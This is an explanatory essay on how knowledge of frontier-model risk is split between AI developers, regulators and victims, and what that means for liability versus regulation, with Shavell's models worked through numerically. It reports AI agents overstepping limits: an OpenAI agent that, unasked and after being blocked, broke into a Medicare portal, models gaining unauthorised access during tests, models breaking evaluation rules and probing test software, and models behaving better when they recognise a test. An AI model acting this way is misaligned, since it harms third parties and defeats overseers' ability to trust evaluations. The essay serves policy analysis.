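# Information asymmetry between AI developers and regulators about model risk

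## What there is to know about a model's risks

Information asymmetry, in economics, is a situation in which one party knows something relevant that another does not. The asymmetry between AI developers and regulators concerns model risk, which is the probability and size of the harm a model may cause through misuse, malfunction or its own unintended actions. The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A classic argument in law and economics holds that who knows more about the risks helps determine whether the law should make companies pay for harm after it happens or set rules for them beforehand.

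A case from 2026 shows the gap. In June, a research team at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, set an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) to study public spending on medicines. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other routes, and got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read non-public files and wrote files to the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline built from emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia,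 the agency that runs the portal, at its address for public tip-offs. Staff there found the message a day and a half later, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

For at least four weeks, OpenAI had a finding about its own model that no Australian authority had. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that even after the notice, officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. The damage seems to have been slight, because the government believed that the agent had reached no personal information. OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

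### The parties and the law

A model's developer is the company that trains it. A deployer is a business or public body that puts the model to use in its own product or work, such as a bank that builds a customer assistant on a model it has licensed. Users are the people who give the model its tasks. A third-party victim suffers harm without having dealt with any of them, so it has had no chance to ask questions or bargain over safety. One organisation can fill several roles. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was developer, deployer and user because its own staff were running an internal model. Services Australia was the third party.

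A regulator has legal power to set or enforce rules for an activity in general, while a court decides whether one particular party must pay another, usually after harm has occurred and on the evidence the two sides bring. Several countries also have AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models, but their access to a model can depend on the developer's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

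Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. For example, a patient who reacts badly to a drug may win damages from the manufacturer. The two main forms of liability are strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, which courts reserve mainly for especially dangerous activities, the injurer pays however careful it was. A demolition firm that uses explosives pays for the neighbour's cracked wall even if it did everything right. Under negligence, the more common rule, the injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so a driver who hits a cyclist may owe nothing if she was driving properly. Ex ante regulation consists of rules that a party must meet before any harm occurs, or regardless of whether it does. For example, a law that makes factories install smoke arrestors applies even to a factory whose smoke has never hurt anyone.

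In theory both forms of liability can produce the right amount of care. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, sets out the standard model. Let *x* be what the injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The total expected cost to society is

*x + p(x)h*

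and the best level of care, *x\**, is the one that makes this sum smallest. Under strict liability the injurer pays for the care and for the harm, so its own expected bill is the same sum and it chooses *x\** of its own accord. Under negligence, suppose that courts set reasonable care at exactly *x\**. An injurer that spends this much owes no damages, and one that spends less faces an expected bill larger than *x\**. It chooses *x\** again.

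Under strict liability, a court has to establish the harm and who caused it, and can leave the injurer to weigh precautions. Under negligence, it must also determine *x\** and observe what the injurer did. The negligence standard therefore leaves out precautions that a court cannot observe, such as, in Shavell's example, how often a driver checks her rear-view mirror. Much of a developer's care is similarly hard to observe, since an outsider will struggle to reconstruct how thoroughly the company looked for a dangerous behaviour before it released a model. A regulator that prescribes precautions must also estimate *x\**, and must do so before any accident has supplied evidence.

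Knowledge is one of four considerations that Shavell had identified two decades earlier. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two methods on these grounds:

- Differences in knowledge about the risky activity. If private parties know more than the public authority, that favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to them. If the authority knows more, that favours regulation.
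- The possibility that injurers cannot pay in full. A firm with $100,000 in assets that may cause $1 million of harm stands to lose only a tenth of what it puts at risk, and liability gives it too little reason for care.
- The chance that injurers escape suit, for instance because victims cannot trace the harm to its source. This weakens liability in the same way.
- Administrative costs. Lawsuits cost money mostly after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to pay inspectors whether or not anything goes wrong.

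Shavell concluded that the law broadly follows these considerations, leaving the typical civil wrong mainly to liability and regulating heavily where an activity threatens health or the environment. In his formal model, published in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), using both methods together is generally best. For frontier models, the consideration in dispute here is knowledge. Ability to pay, the chance of being sued and administrative costs are relevant here where they affect what the parties have reason to find out.

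### Five kinds of knowledge

Shavell's comparison needs an answer to "who knows more about the risk?", and for a frontier model that question has at least five parts.

Part of knowing a model's risks is knowing what it can do. The Medicare agent, for example, could find and exploit a flaw in a government server. Developers are well placed to learn this because they can test a model before anyone else has it and with its safeguards removed. Their advantage shrinks after release, when outsiders can run their own tests.

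A model's tendencies are distinct from its abilities. Plenty of software could be used to attack a server but never is unless somebody directs it. The Australian government was troubled that nobody had directed this agent to break in. "It wasn't asked to," said Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister. Tendencies of this kind may appear in only one run out of many thousands, so the developer, which usually has the most records of runs, has the best chance of seeing them. Tests are a weaker guide to tendencies than to abilities, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, found that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often.

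A model's risks also depend on the safeguards around it, such as filters on its answers, limits on the tools it can use, and monitoring by people or programs. The developer knows which safeguards it has built, and the deployer knows which it has added or switched off. Outsiders can test the safeguards on a public product, but they can see little of those that apply inside the company. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a regulator who had studied only the public models would have been wrong about the safeguards on this agent.

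Developers know less about how their models are used. A hospital knows whether its doctors check a model's summaries or paste them straight into patients' files. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can see the requests and answers, but often not what people do with them. If it has published the model for anyone to download, it may see none of this.

The last thing to know is what harm results. Victims are the obvious people to know this, since they feel the loss, but they may not be able to trace it to a model. A person defrauded by a convincing message may never learn that a machine wrote it. Services Australia did not even know it had suffered a breach until OpenAI emailed it. Someone also has to collect separate cases before they amount to knowledge of a risk, and no one has done this thoroughly for some well-documented harms. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals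 are using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

An estimate of risk needs all five. A developer may measure its model's hacking ability precisely and still badly misjudge the danger if it does not know who will use the model or how well the likely targets protect themselves. A deployer that has gone a year without an incident may have no idea what the same model could do with other users. A developer can therefore know more than the regulator about all five and still know too little to choose the right precautions.

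### Three problems under one name

Discussions of AI often use "information asymmetry" for three difficulties, although the phrase suggests only one, in which one party has a fact that another needs but can't get.

In the simplest case, one side knows a fact and the other does not. Economists call such facts private information. The Medicare breach was an example from 12 August, at the latest, until Services Australia opened its mail in September. A duty to report would require the party that holds private information to share it with the regulator. Liability would give that party a reason to act on the information without requiring disclosure.

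Before August, by contrast, neither side seems to have known about the breach. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) describes it in the headline as the latest such incident to escape the company's notice for months. OpenAI had records of the run, but a record among billions is of no use until somebody reads it. A reporting duty would have produced nothing in July because there was no finding to report. Nobody had searched the records, so it is useful to ask whether a legal rule gives someone a reason to search.

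Developers can also test for a risk and still not know whether it is real. Bengio and colleagues describe how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If the danger was not real, those companies took on an unnecessary burden. Governments face the same choice, on a larger scale, between acting early and waiting for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed.

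Biased judgement is a separate problem, in which one side has the facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose a demolition firm could put up a $5,000 barrier that cuts the chance of a $1 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The barrier is worth building because it saves $10,000 in expected harm. A manager who knows the site thoroughly, but thinks accidents are a tenth as likely as they are, puts the saving at $1,000 and doesn't build it. She makes this choice even if the firm is strictly liable and could pay the damages, because liability works through the injurer's own estimate of the probability of an accident. *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability*, a chapter from a law and economics textbook, says that liability may fail to produce the right precautions when people cannot calculate risks correctly, and that such errors can also lead to far too much care. Giving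 the manager more data may not help. She needs someone else to check her judgement, or a rule that does not depend on it.

This distinction affects Shavell's comparison of liability with regulation. If developers have private information and judge it soundly, his argument favours liability. If they misjudge it, knowing more helps them much less, and a regulator with fewer facts and no product to sell might choose better precautions. If nobody knows the risks, neither liability nor regulation can rely on an informed party.

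There are four competing views on which of these situations describes frontier AI. The first is that developers know most, since they build the models and test them first. The second is that regulators could know more, because they could compare all the companies while each company sees mainly itself. The third is that deployers, users and victims have the advantage, because harm appears when models are used, often where the developer can't see it. The fourth is that nobody yet knows enough for it to matter much who knows more. The disagreement is largely about facts: how well developers understand their own models, whether commercial pressure distorts their judgement, and how much reporting laws and outside evaluators working within the companies can reveal. The effect of liability is also disputed. A developer that must pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers early, but it also has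 a reason not to look if proof that it knew of a danger would count against it in court.

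## Comparing liability and regulation when each side knows something different

Often, the company knows some things about a risk and the authority knows others, which makes it harder to choose between liability and regulation than if one side knew everything relevant. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) formally models this situation. The model compares the two methods by the total cost of precautions and accidents, so it can be used to calculate what better knowledge is worth and how large a mistake would cancel its value.

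### Care under each rule

As before, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident and *h* the harm. Each extra dollar of care lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. Calculus gives the condition for the level of care that minimises *x + p(x)h*:

*−p′(x)h = 1*

Here *p′(x)* is the rate at which the probability changes as care rises, and is negative. The left side is the expected harm that one more dollar of care prevents, and the right side is that dollar. A party should therefore spend until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The best level of care, *x\*(h)*, rises with *h*, so a warehouse of dynamite calls for more spending than a warehouse of paint.

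Shavell then lets the harm, *h*, differ between parties. Each party knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* is distributed across the group.

Suppose first that the law relies on strict liability, victims always sue, and injurers can always pay. Each party then chooses *x\*(h)* for its own *h*. No official has to know *h* in advance, because a court needs to measure the harm only after it has happened. To drop the assumptions about suit and payment, let *q* be the probability of a suit and *y* the party's assets. The party's expected bill is then

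*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The party behaves as if the harm were *q · min(h, y)*, which is less than the truth. For example, if victims sue 90 per cent of the time and assets are ample, it acts as if the harm were 10 per cent smaller than it is. This is what economists mean by diluted incentives. Parties take too little care, although the more dangerous ones still take more than the safer ones. That stops being true once the harm exceeds a party's assets, because a party that is already risking everything it owns has no reason to spend more on preventing a larger loss.

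A regulator can require care directly, whether or not anyone would sue. Because it cannot tell how dangerous each party is, it must set one standard, *s*, for all of them. The expected cost per party is *s + p(s)E[h]*, where *E[h]* is the average harm, and the standard that minimises this cost is *x\*(E[h])*. This standard is right for a party of average danger, but it makes safer parties spend too much on care and lets more dangerous parties spend too little.

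Liability does badly when its incentives are heavily diluted, for example because victims seldom sue. Regulation then works better, as it does when all parties pose nearly the same danger, but it does badly when the danger varies widely among them. Shavell found that using both is best unless dilution is absent or severe, with a lower standard than the regulator would set if regulation were used alone. He assumes strict liability but notes that a negligence rule would give essentially the same kind of results.

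### The numerical example

In Shavell's example, the harm that a party would cause is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. The probability of an accident is *p(x) = e^(−x/10)*, which means that every $7 or so of additional care halves it. The condition for the best level of care then becomes

*x\*(h) = 10 ln(h/10)*

where *ln* is the natural logarithm. The average harm is $55,000, so the best uniform standard is 10 ln(5,500), or $86.12. The table compares that standard with the best level of care for three of the parties. The last column, worked out from the same formula, gives the expected cost of the mismatch.

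| Harm if an accident happens | Best care | Care under the standard | Cost of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $69.08 | $86.12 | $8.87 |
| $55,000 | $86.12 | $86.12 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $92.10 | $86.12 | $2.20 |

The safest party loses most. It spends $17 more than it should and prevents only about $8 of expected harm by doing so.

Shavell compares the uniform standard with liability when limited assets and the chance of escaping suit dilute liability's effect. Liability does better when parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90 per cent chance of suit. By his formulas, it then costs about $0.11 a party more than the ideal, compared with $1.51 more for the standard. When parties have $60,000 and face a 50 per cent chance of suit, liability costs $4.83 more than the ideal, so the standard does better. The standard's figure is still $1.51 because it does not depend on what the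 parties own or whether anyone sues them.

### When the regulator also has private knowledge

So far the regulator has known strictly less than the parties. In an extension of the model, Shavell gives it some knowledge of its own by splitting the harm in two:

*h = h₁ + h₂*

The component *h₁* represents firm-specific risk. It differs from party to party, and only the party itself knows its value. The other component, *h₂*, represents common risk, which is the same for everyone, and only the regulator knows it. The parties know only the possible values of *h₂* and how likely each one is.

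Suppose several factories store the same solvent. Each factory knows how much it keeps and how close its neighbours live. A health agency has studied the medical records of workers from all the factories and found that the solvent causes cancer, which adds to the harm from any leak. Under liability, each factory chooses its level of care based on its own stock and neighbours, but without the agency's finding. A uniform standard takes the finding into account but ignores the differences between factories. The best standard is now *x\*(E[h₁] + h₂)*, so it rises and falls with the common risk, *h₂*.

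If the common risk *h₂* is higher than the parties expect, they take even less care than they would from diluted incentives alone. If it is lower, their excess caution offsets some of the dilution. Regulation therefore does better than liability when *h₂* is much higher than the parties expect.

Shavell assumes that the agency does not tell the factories what it has found, because information about risk can be too complex or technical to pass on. If the factories did learn *h₂* and believed it, they would know everything, and the only remaining argument for regulation would be that liability's incentives are diluted.

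In the numerical version, *h₁* is uniformly distributed between $0 and $90,000, and *h₂*, the common risk, is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The parties therefore expect the common risk to average $10,000. The regulator knows its true value and sets a standard of $84.12, $86.12 or $87.80 respectively. When parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, liability alone still does better than regulation alone at all three values of *h₂*.

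At the highest value, a common risk of $20,000, liability does better than the standard by only about 14 cents per party, according to a calculation from Shavell's formulas. If the risk were $30,000, which the parties had ruled out, the standard would do better by more than a dollar. In this example, the regulator's knowledge changes which approach is better only if it concerns a danger greater than the parties had thought possible.

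### How much private knowledge is worth

Shavell did not calculate the value of private knowledge separately from the effects of dilution, but his example makes this easy to do. The new calculation below uses the basic version of the example, in which harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. It assumes that victims always sue and injurers always pay in full, so the two rules differ only in what each side knows.

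A party that knows its own harm and takes the best level of care faces an accident probability of *10/h*, so its expected harm is always $10. Its total cost is *x\*(h)* + $10. Under the uniform standard, the average total cost is *x\*(E[h])* + $10. The difference, averaged over all the parties, is the value of private knowledge:

*10(ln E[h] − E[ln h])*

Here *E[ln h]* is the average of the logarithms, which is below the logarithm of the average unless *h* is the same for every party. With Shavell's figures, knowing each party's own risk saves about $1.50 a party. That is less than 2 per cent of the total cost of care and accidents, which averages about $95.

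Now suppose that the parties are liable but act on only a fraction, *m*, of the true harm. A party in this position saves some money on care, while its expected harm rises from $10 to *$10/m*. The net cost of its error is

*10(ln m + 1/m − 1)*

| Fraction of the true harm that parties act on | Cost of the error, per party |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | $0.06 |
| 0.75 | $0.46 |
| 0.6 | $1.56 |
| 0.5 | $3.07 |
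| 0.1 | $66.97 |

Small errors cost very little, because spending slightly too little on care saves almost as much as it loses. The cost rises quickly with larger errors, reaching $1.50 when *m* is about 0.6. Once the parties underestimate the harm by about 40 per cent, they therefore lose the advantage of knowing more, and a regulator that knows only the correct average would do better. Overestimating the harm is less costly. A party that believes the harm is twice its true size wastes $1.93.

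The formula is the same whether a party underestimates the size of the harm or the probability of an accident. The demolition manager who thought accidents were a tenth as likely as they were would be in the bottom row of the table. Errors of judgement also combine with diluted incentives. If victims sue 90 per cent of the time and a party underestimates the harm by a third, it acts on 0.9 × 0.67, or 60 per cent, of the true harm. Neither problem alone would cancel the advantage of private knowledge, but the two together do.

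The figure of 40 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate for AI. It depends on how much the parties differ and on the exponential formula for *p(x)*, but not on the 10 in that formula, which cancels out. If harm ran only from $40,000 to $70,000, an underestimate of about 14 per cent would remove the advantage. If harm ran from $10,000 to $1 million, with parties spread evenly on a logarithmic scale (as many below $100,000 as above it), it would take an underestimate of about 64 per cent. The case for relying on developers' private knowledge is therefore stronger the more their models differ in the danger they pose.

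### Firm-specific and common risk in AI

For a frontier model, firm-specific risk includes the tendencies that the company's training produced in the model, the quality of the company's safeguards, and how it uses models internally. Common risk includes weaknesses in methods that all developers use, and the number of criminals who would use any capable model they could get. In the equations, *h* is the size of the harm, but it can stand for anything that scales expected harm, including a higher chance of an accident, because only the product *p(x)h* matters.

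Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that examines frontier models but does not regulate them, show both components in one behaviour. AISI hid a string of letters and numbers in simulated computer systems and asked models to find it by hacking, within stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, or probed the testing software for the answer. A developer that saw this only in its own model might have blamed its own training. Since every model tested did it, some of the risk seems to be common.

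The methods of cheating varied widely between models, and more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concluded that each model's training techniques, and not just its ability, substantially shape the behaviour. This part of the risk is specific to each firm, and AISI could not see all of it. It lacked full access to the reasoning that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, wrote out as they worked. Its counts of cheating are also minimums, because the automated monitor that searched the records may have missed some cases.

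Safeguards follow a similar pattern. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of its tests. The British government announced it in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, saying that testers could bypass every system's safeguards in some way, but that protection still varied between companies. A uniform standard could address the shared weakness, but it would demand too much of some companies and too little of others.

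It can be hard to tell whether an incident comes from a company's own failure or from a cause it shares with other companies. *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to those systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident days earlier. In August, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service, much as other companies' models had, according to *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Reuters, 2026). Each company might have seen its own incident as a failure in its own procedures. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that all three had used the same outside testing firm, which suggests a common cause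 that no company would have found in its own records alone.

That example also shows a difficulty in applying Shavell's extension to AI. The companies had made their incidents public, so a journalist could compare them without regulatory powers. AISI also publishes many of its findings. Once common risk is public, the regulator no longer has private knowledge of it, and developers are among the people best able to understand a technical warning. Regulation keeps an advantage in knowledge only if the regulator holds evidence it cannot share, such as companies' trade secrets, or if developers fail to act on what it tells them.

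Developers may also understand much of the common risk before any regulator does. Shavell thought it plausible that authorities knew more about many health and environmental risks, because assessing them takes medical, epidemiological or ecological expertise. In AI, most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an "enormous asymmetry" in technical knowledge between frontier developers and nearly everyone else, including regulators, courts and academic experts. If he is right, the basic model may describe AI better than the extension does, and the case for regulation must rest largely on diluted incentives.

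There is good reason to expect dilution. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that victims of AI-assisted theft may never learn that AI was involved, and that a catastrophe could cause more harm than any developer could pay for. Both *q* and *y* could therefore be small for some of the most serious risks, and a regulator with modest knowledge could then do better than a well-informed developer facing too little liability.

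### What the model leaves out

In Shavell's model, somebody knows each part of the risk. Frontier AI may pose dangers that neither developers nor regulators have recognised, and neither rule can address those. By the formula above, if both sides miss half of the harm, the cost per party rises by $3.07 under either rule, and liability keeps its $1.50 advantage. Equally shared ignorance therefore makes the outcome worse without changing which rule is better. The form of liability may still matter. Teitelbaum argues that when people are not yet aware of a danger, such as a product that no one knew could injure, negligence has an advantage over strict liability because a court's standard of due care spreads knowledge of the danger.

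Shavell's model also has only two sources of knowledge, the party and the regulator. Much of what determines the harm from a frontier AI model may be known only to a deployer, or to a company that modifies the model for its own product. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that the original developer probably cannot predict every risk that such changes create. In that case neither the original developer nor the regulator knows *h₁*, and making the developer liable would not bring the missing knowledge into its decisions. Liability rules would also have to specify which company pays. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study this choice in a theoretical model of harm from hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. They find that making the businesses that operate the systems liable can be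 desirable, but only if it leads them to monitor the systems, and that the best arrangement may change as the technology develops.

Information is also free in the model. Each party already knows its own *h₁*, whereas a developer has to spend money and time on tests, and its legal position may influence how thoroughly it tests. In the numerical example, a strictly liable party that knew only the average risk would spend $86.12 on care, the same as under the uniform standard. Learning its own risk would save it about $1.50 on average, so it would not pay more than that for the information. If information costs more than it saves, liability loses its advantage even though every party is rational and has full incentives.

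Shavell named administrative costs, which tend to favour liability, as an important omission from his model. In his example, the average probability of an accident under liability is about 0.0003, and he supposes that each accident costs the legal system $200, so the expected cost is about 6 cents per party. When liability and regulation perform almost equally well, as in the case with a common risk of $20,000, an inspection costing a few dollars would outweigh any benefit from the regulator's knowledge. Shavell (2012) later showed in a separate model that the negligence rule is inherently cheaper to enforce than regulation. The comparison may favour liability less in AI, where a single lawsuit could require months of work by scarce experts.

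Finally, the regulator in the model wants only to minimise total costs and knows the average harm exactly. Real regulators do not reliably meet either assumption. Shavell acknowledged that interest groups influence actual choices between liability and regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain undue influence over an agency. They suggest that lawsuits are harder to influence because they are spread across many courts, though companies can also lobby to change liability law.

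The formula for developers' errors also gives the cost of a regulator's error about the average harm. Suppose that developers act on half of the true harm, which costs $3.07 a party. The uniform standard costs $1.50 because it treats different parties alike. That leaves about $1.57 for the regulator's own error, so it must recognise at least 60 per cent of the average harm to do better than liability. To check this, a government would have to compare its own error with the developers' without knowing either exactly. It may not even know what developers believe. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), developers hold different beliefs about the risks, and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

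## The view that developers know most

A regulator that cannot observe what developers believe about a risk usually cannot observe their evidence either. On the first of the four competing views, developers have the best evidence about frontier models, so the law should give them a reason to act on it instead of relying on an agency that would have to get that evidence from them.

### What developers have and outsiders lack

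Much of what a developer knows comes from having built the model and run it:

- Training data. The company chose the data and knows what it left out. As Bengio and colleagues note, filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for example about biological threats.
- Problems met in training. Staff see early versions of a model misbehave, and they know which problems they fixed and which they only reduced.
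- Results on unreleased versions. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones, so their tests can reveal a danger before any outsider could encounter it.
- Internal deployment. Employees may use a model for research, programming and the training of its successors.
- Safeguard failures. A company that tries to fool its own monitoring learns which tricks work. It has a good reason not to publish them, since attackers could use them too.
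- Usage logs. The company has these for any model that it runs on its own computers.

Outsiders can learn least about internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. It adds that when a law covers only models above a certain level of computing power or capability, a regulator may need those figures to show that the law applies but have no authority to demand them until it has done so.

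*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists missing facts for companies to report, including how long internal models work without a human steering them, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and who has access. Anthropic has said that its staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of development. A California law and a European code of practice now call for some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what companies must disclose.

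Giving a regulator all of a developer's documents would not close the information gap, because the regulator would still need people who could interpret them and computers on which to test the model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identifies seven advantages that AI companies have over people who sue them: access to the model, its data, its documentation and its logs, as well as expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. A regulator could not check a developer's account by training a similar model, because that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

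### The argument from disagreement

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, is the main advocate of this view. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) starts from experts' disagreement about the size of the risk. Some researchers believe advanced AI is likely to threaten human survival soon, while others think such fears are overblown and early rules would stifle useful innovation.

A legislature has to take a position on this dispute before it can write a rule. Strict rules impose large costs from the start, so legislators must decide whether the danger justifies them. An agency that approves models before release has the same difficulty, because it must decide which risks are acceptable. Weil expects the result to be paralysis, or rules that are much too weak or much too strict.

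Under liability, nobody has to settle the dispute in advance. The legislature decides only that a company will pay for the harm it causes, and each developer chooses its own precautions. A developer that privately thinks its model is dangerous has a reason to spend more on safety, whatever its executives tell the public.

Suppose a $10 million monitoring system would reduce the probability of a $10 billion accident. Legislators cannot agree on whether to require it, because some think it would reduce the probability by 1 percentage point, saving $100 million in expected harm, while others think the reduction would be 0.01 points, worth only $1 million. Two developers have tested their own models. The first finds that the system would cut its risk by 0.5 points, worth $50 million, and the second finds a reduction of 0.05 points, worth $5 million. If both expect to pay for accidents in full,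 the first buys the system and the second does not. Both choices are right, and a rule that required the same of both companies would be wrong for one of them.

A company that knows about a danger may still not act on it. Weil observes that users who suffer harm can take their business elsewhere, but third-party victims have no such influence. Without liability, a developer could know exactly what its model might do to them and still save money by ignoring the risk.

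The argument also covers precautions that no one has invented yet. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, says that rules are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but bad at making them look for better ones. Better practices are needed because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to redesign its models, study how they work internally, or test them for longer. Weil suggests, for example, deploying models broadly inside the company before release. That could reveal problems early, but it would also move part of the risk inside the company, where outsiders see least.

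### What each rule requires a court to know

The argument fits strict liability much better than negligence, because a court needs much of the same knowledge to judge reasonable care as a regulator needs to write a rule. The court does have the advantage of examining one accident after it has happened, while a regulator has to anticipate many.

| What the court or regulator must determine | Strict liability | Negligence | Ex ante regulation |
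|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Yes, afterwards | Yes, afterwards | Yes, as a forecast |
| Whether this model caused it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which precautions were worth taking | No | Yes, afterwards | Yes, in advance |
| Whether a missing precaution caused the harm | No | Yes | No |

In Shavell's model, a strictly liable developer takes the right level of care, *x\*(h)*, even if no one else knows *h*. Under negligence, it does so only if it expects the court to work out *h* afterwards. A court that cannot do this, and instead compares every developer with the same industry practice, in effect applies a uniform standard after the accident. A developer that knows its model is unusually dangerous then has no reason to exceed that standard, because meeting it is enough to avoid liability.

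Weil expects courts to examine AI companies narrowly, by checking whether they used well-established safety techniques. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, he says, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Courts would likewise not examine the decision to build or release a model with a poorly understood ability, even though the developer's private knowledge matters most there.

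Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, rejects this prediction. He points out that a company can be negligent simply by putting something too dangerous on the market. In 2014, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers in the cases he examined said they had taken reasonable precautions.

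If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence law covers more of the important decisions, but it also requires courts to know more. To decide whether a company should have released a frontier model at all, a court has to weigh the model's benefits against its dangers. Weil argues that legislators cannot agree on a similar question.

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for the clearest cases. If an AI agent told to make money stole from a stranger's bank account, the stranger could put the case before a jury by showing what the agent did, without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Under a stronger version, the developer, which has the records, would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts could apply the doctrine when a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or when it violates clear expectations of safety.

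The doctrine would help less when a mistake is harder to classify. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a patient who dies after a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The court would then have to judge the developer's care in the ordinary way. He argues that it could do this without understanding how the model works internally, since courts already judge carmakers by their policies, their decisions and their cars' accident rates.

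One advantage of negligence over strict liability is that a victim who has to prove carelessness has a reason to find out what the company knew, and the lawsuit may make it public. For example, a family suing OpenAI over their son's suicide alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Strict liability gives victims less reason to investigate, so it can make a developer act on private information without informing anyone else. Ramakrishnan thinks this difference is modest, because evidence of bad conduct can increase the damages under strict liability too.

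### Harms too large to pay for

Strict liability reduces what a court needs to know only if the developer can pay for the harm. For risks of larger harm, Weil proposes extra damages after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, where 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages are $10 million. If the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the developer would owe another $2 billion, or $20 million for each victim.

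To calculate that sum, the jury needs a probability for something that did not happen. At 0.02 per cent, the extra damages would be $200 million, and at 2 per cent they would be $20 billion. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by at least this factor of 100, so the dispute that liability was meant to avoid recurs in court. Weil acknowledges the difficulty but replies that any policy requires such an estimate, and that a jury makes it later than a regulator would, after seeing how the system failed. That is an advantage over regulation, but it still leaves a public body to settle the disagreement.

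Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better for such risks. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of damage under the first and $5 trillion under the second, but the second is more profitable. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either catastrophe, so it chooses the second. Under negligence it has some reason to choose the first, because a jury might find that it took reasonable care and owes nothing. This works only if the jury can recognise the safer choice, which again requires technical knowledge.

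Weil also suggests compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. Before deploying a system, a developer would have to convince an insurer that the system was safe enough or find investors willing to bear the risk. This would give some of the developer's private information to another party with money at stake. Weil concedes that the insurance requirement is partly a form of ex ante regulation.

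### Judges without expertise and victims without evidence

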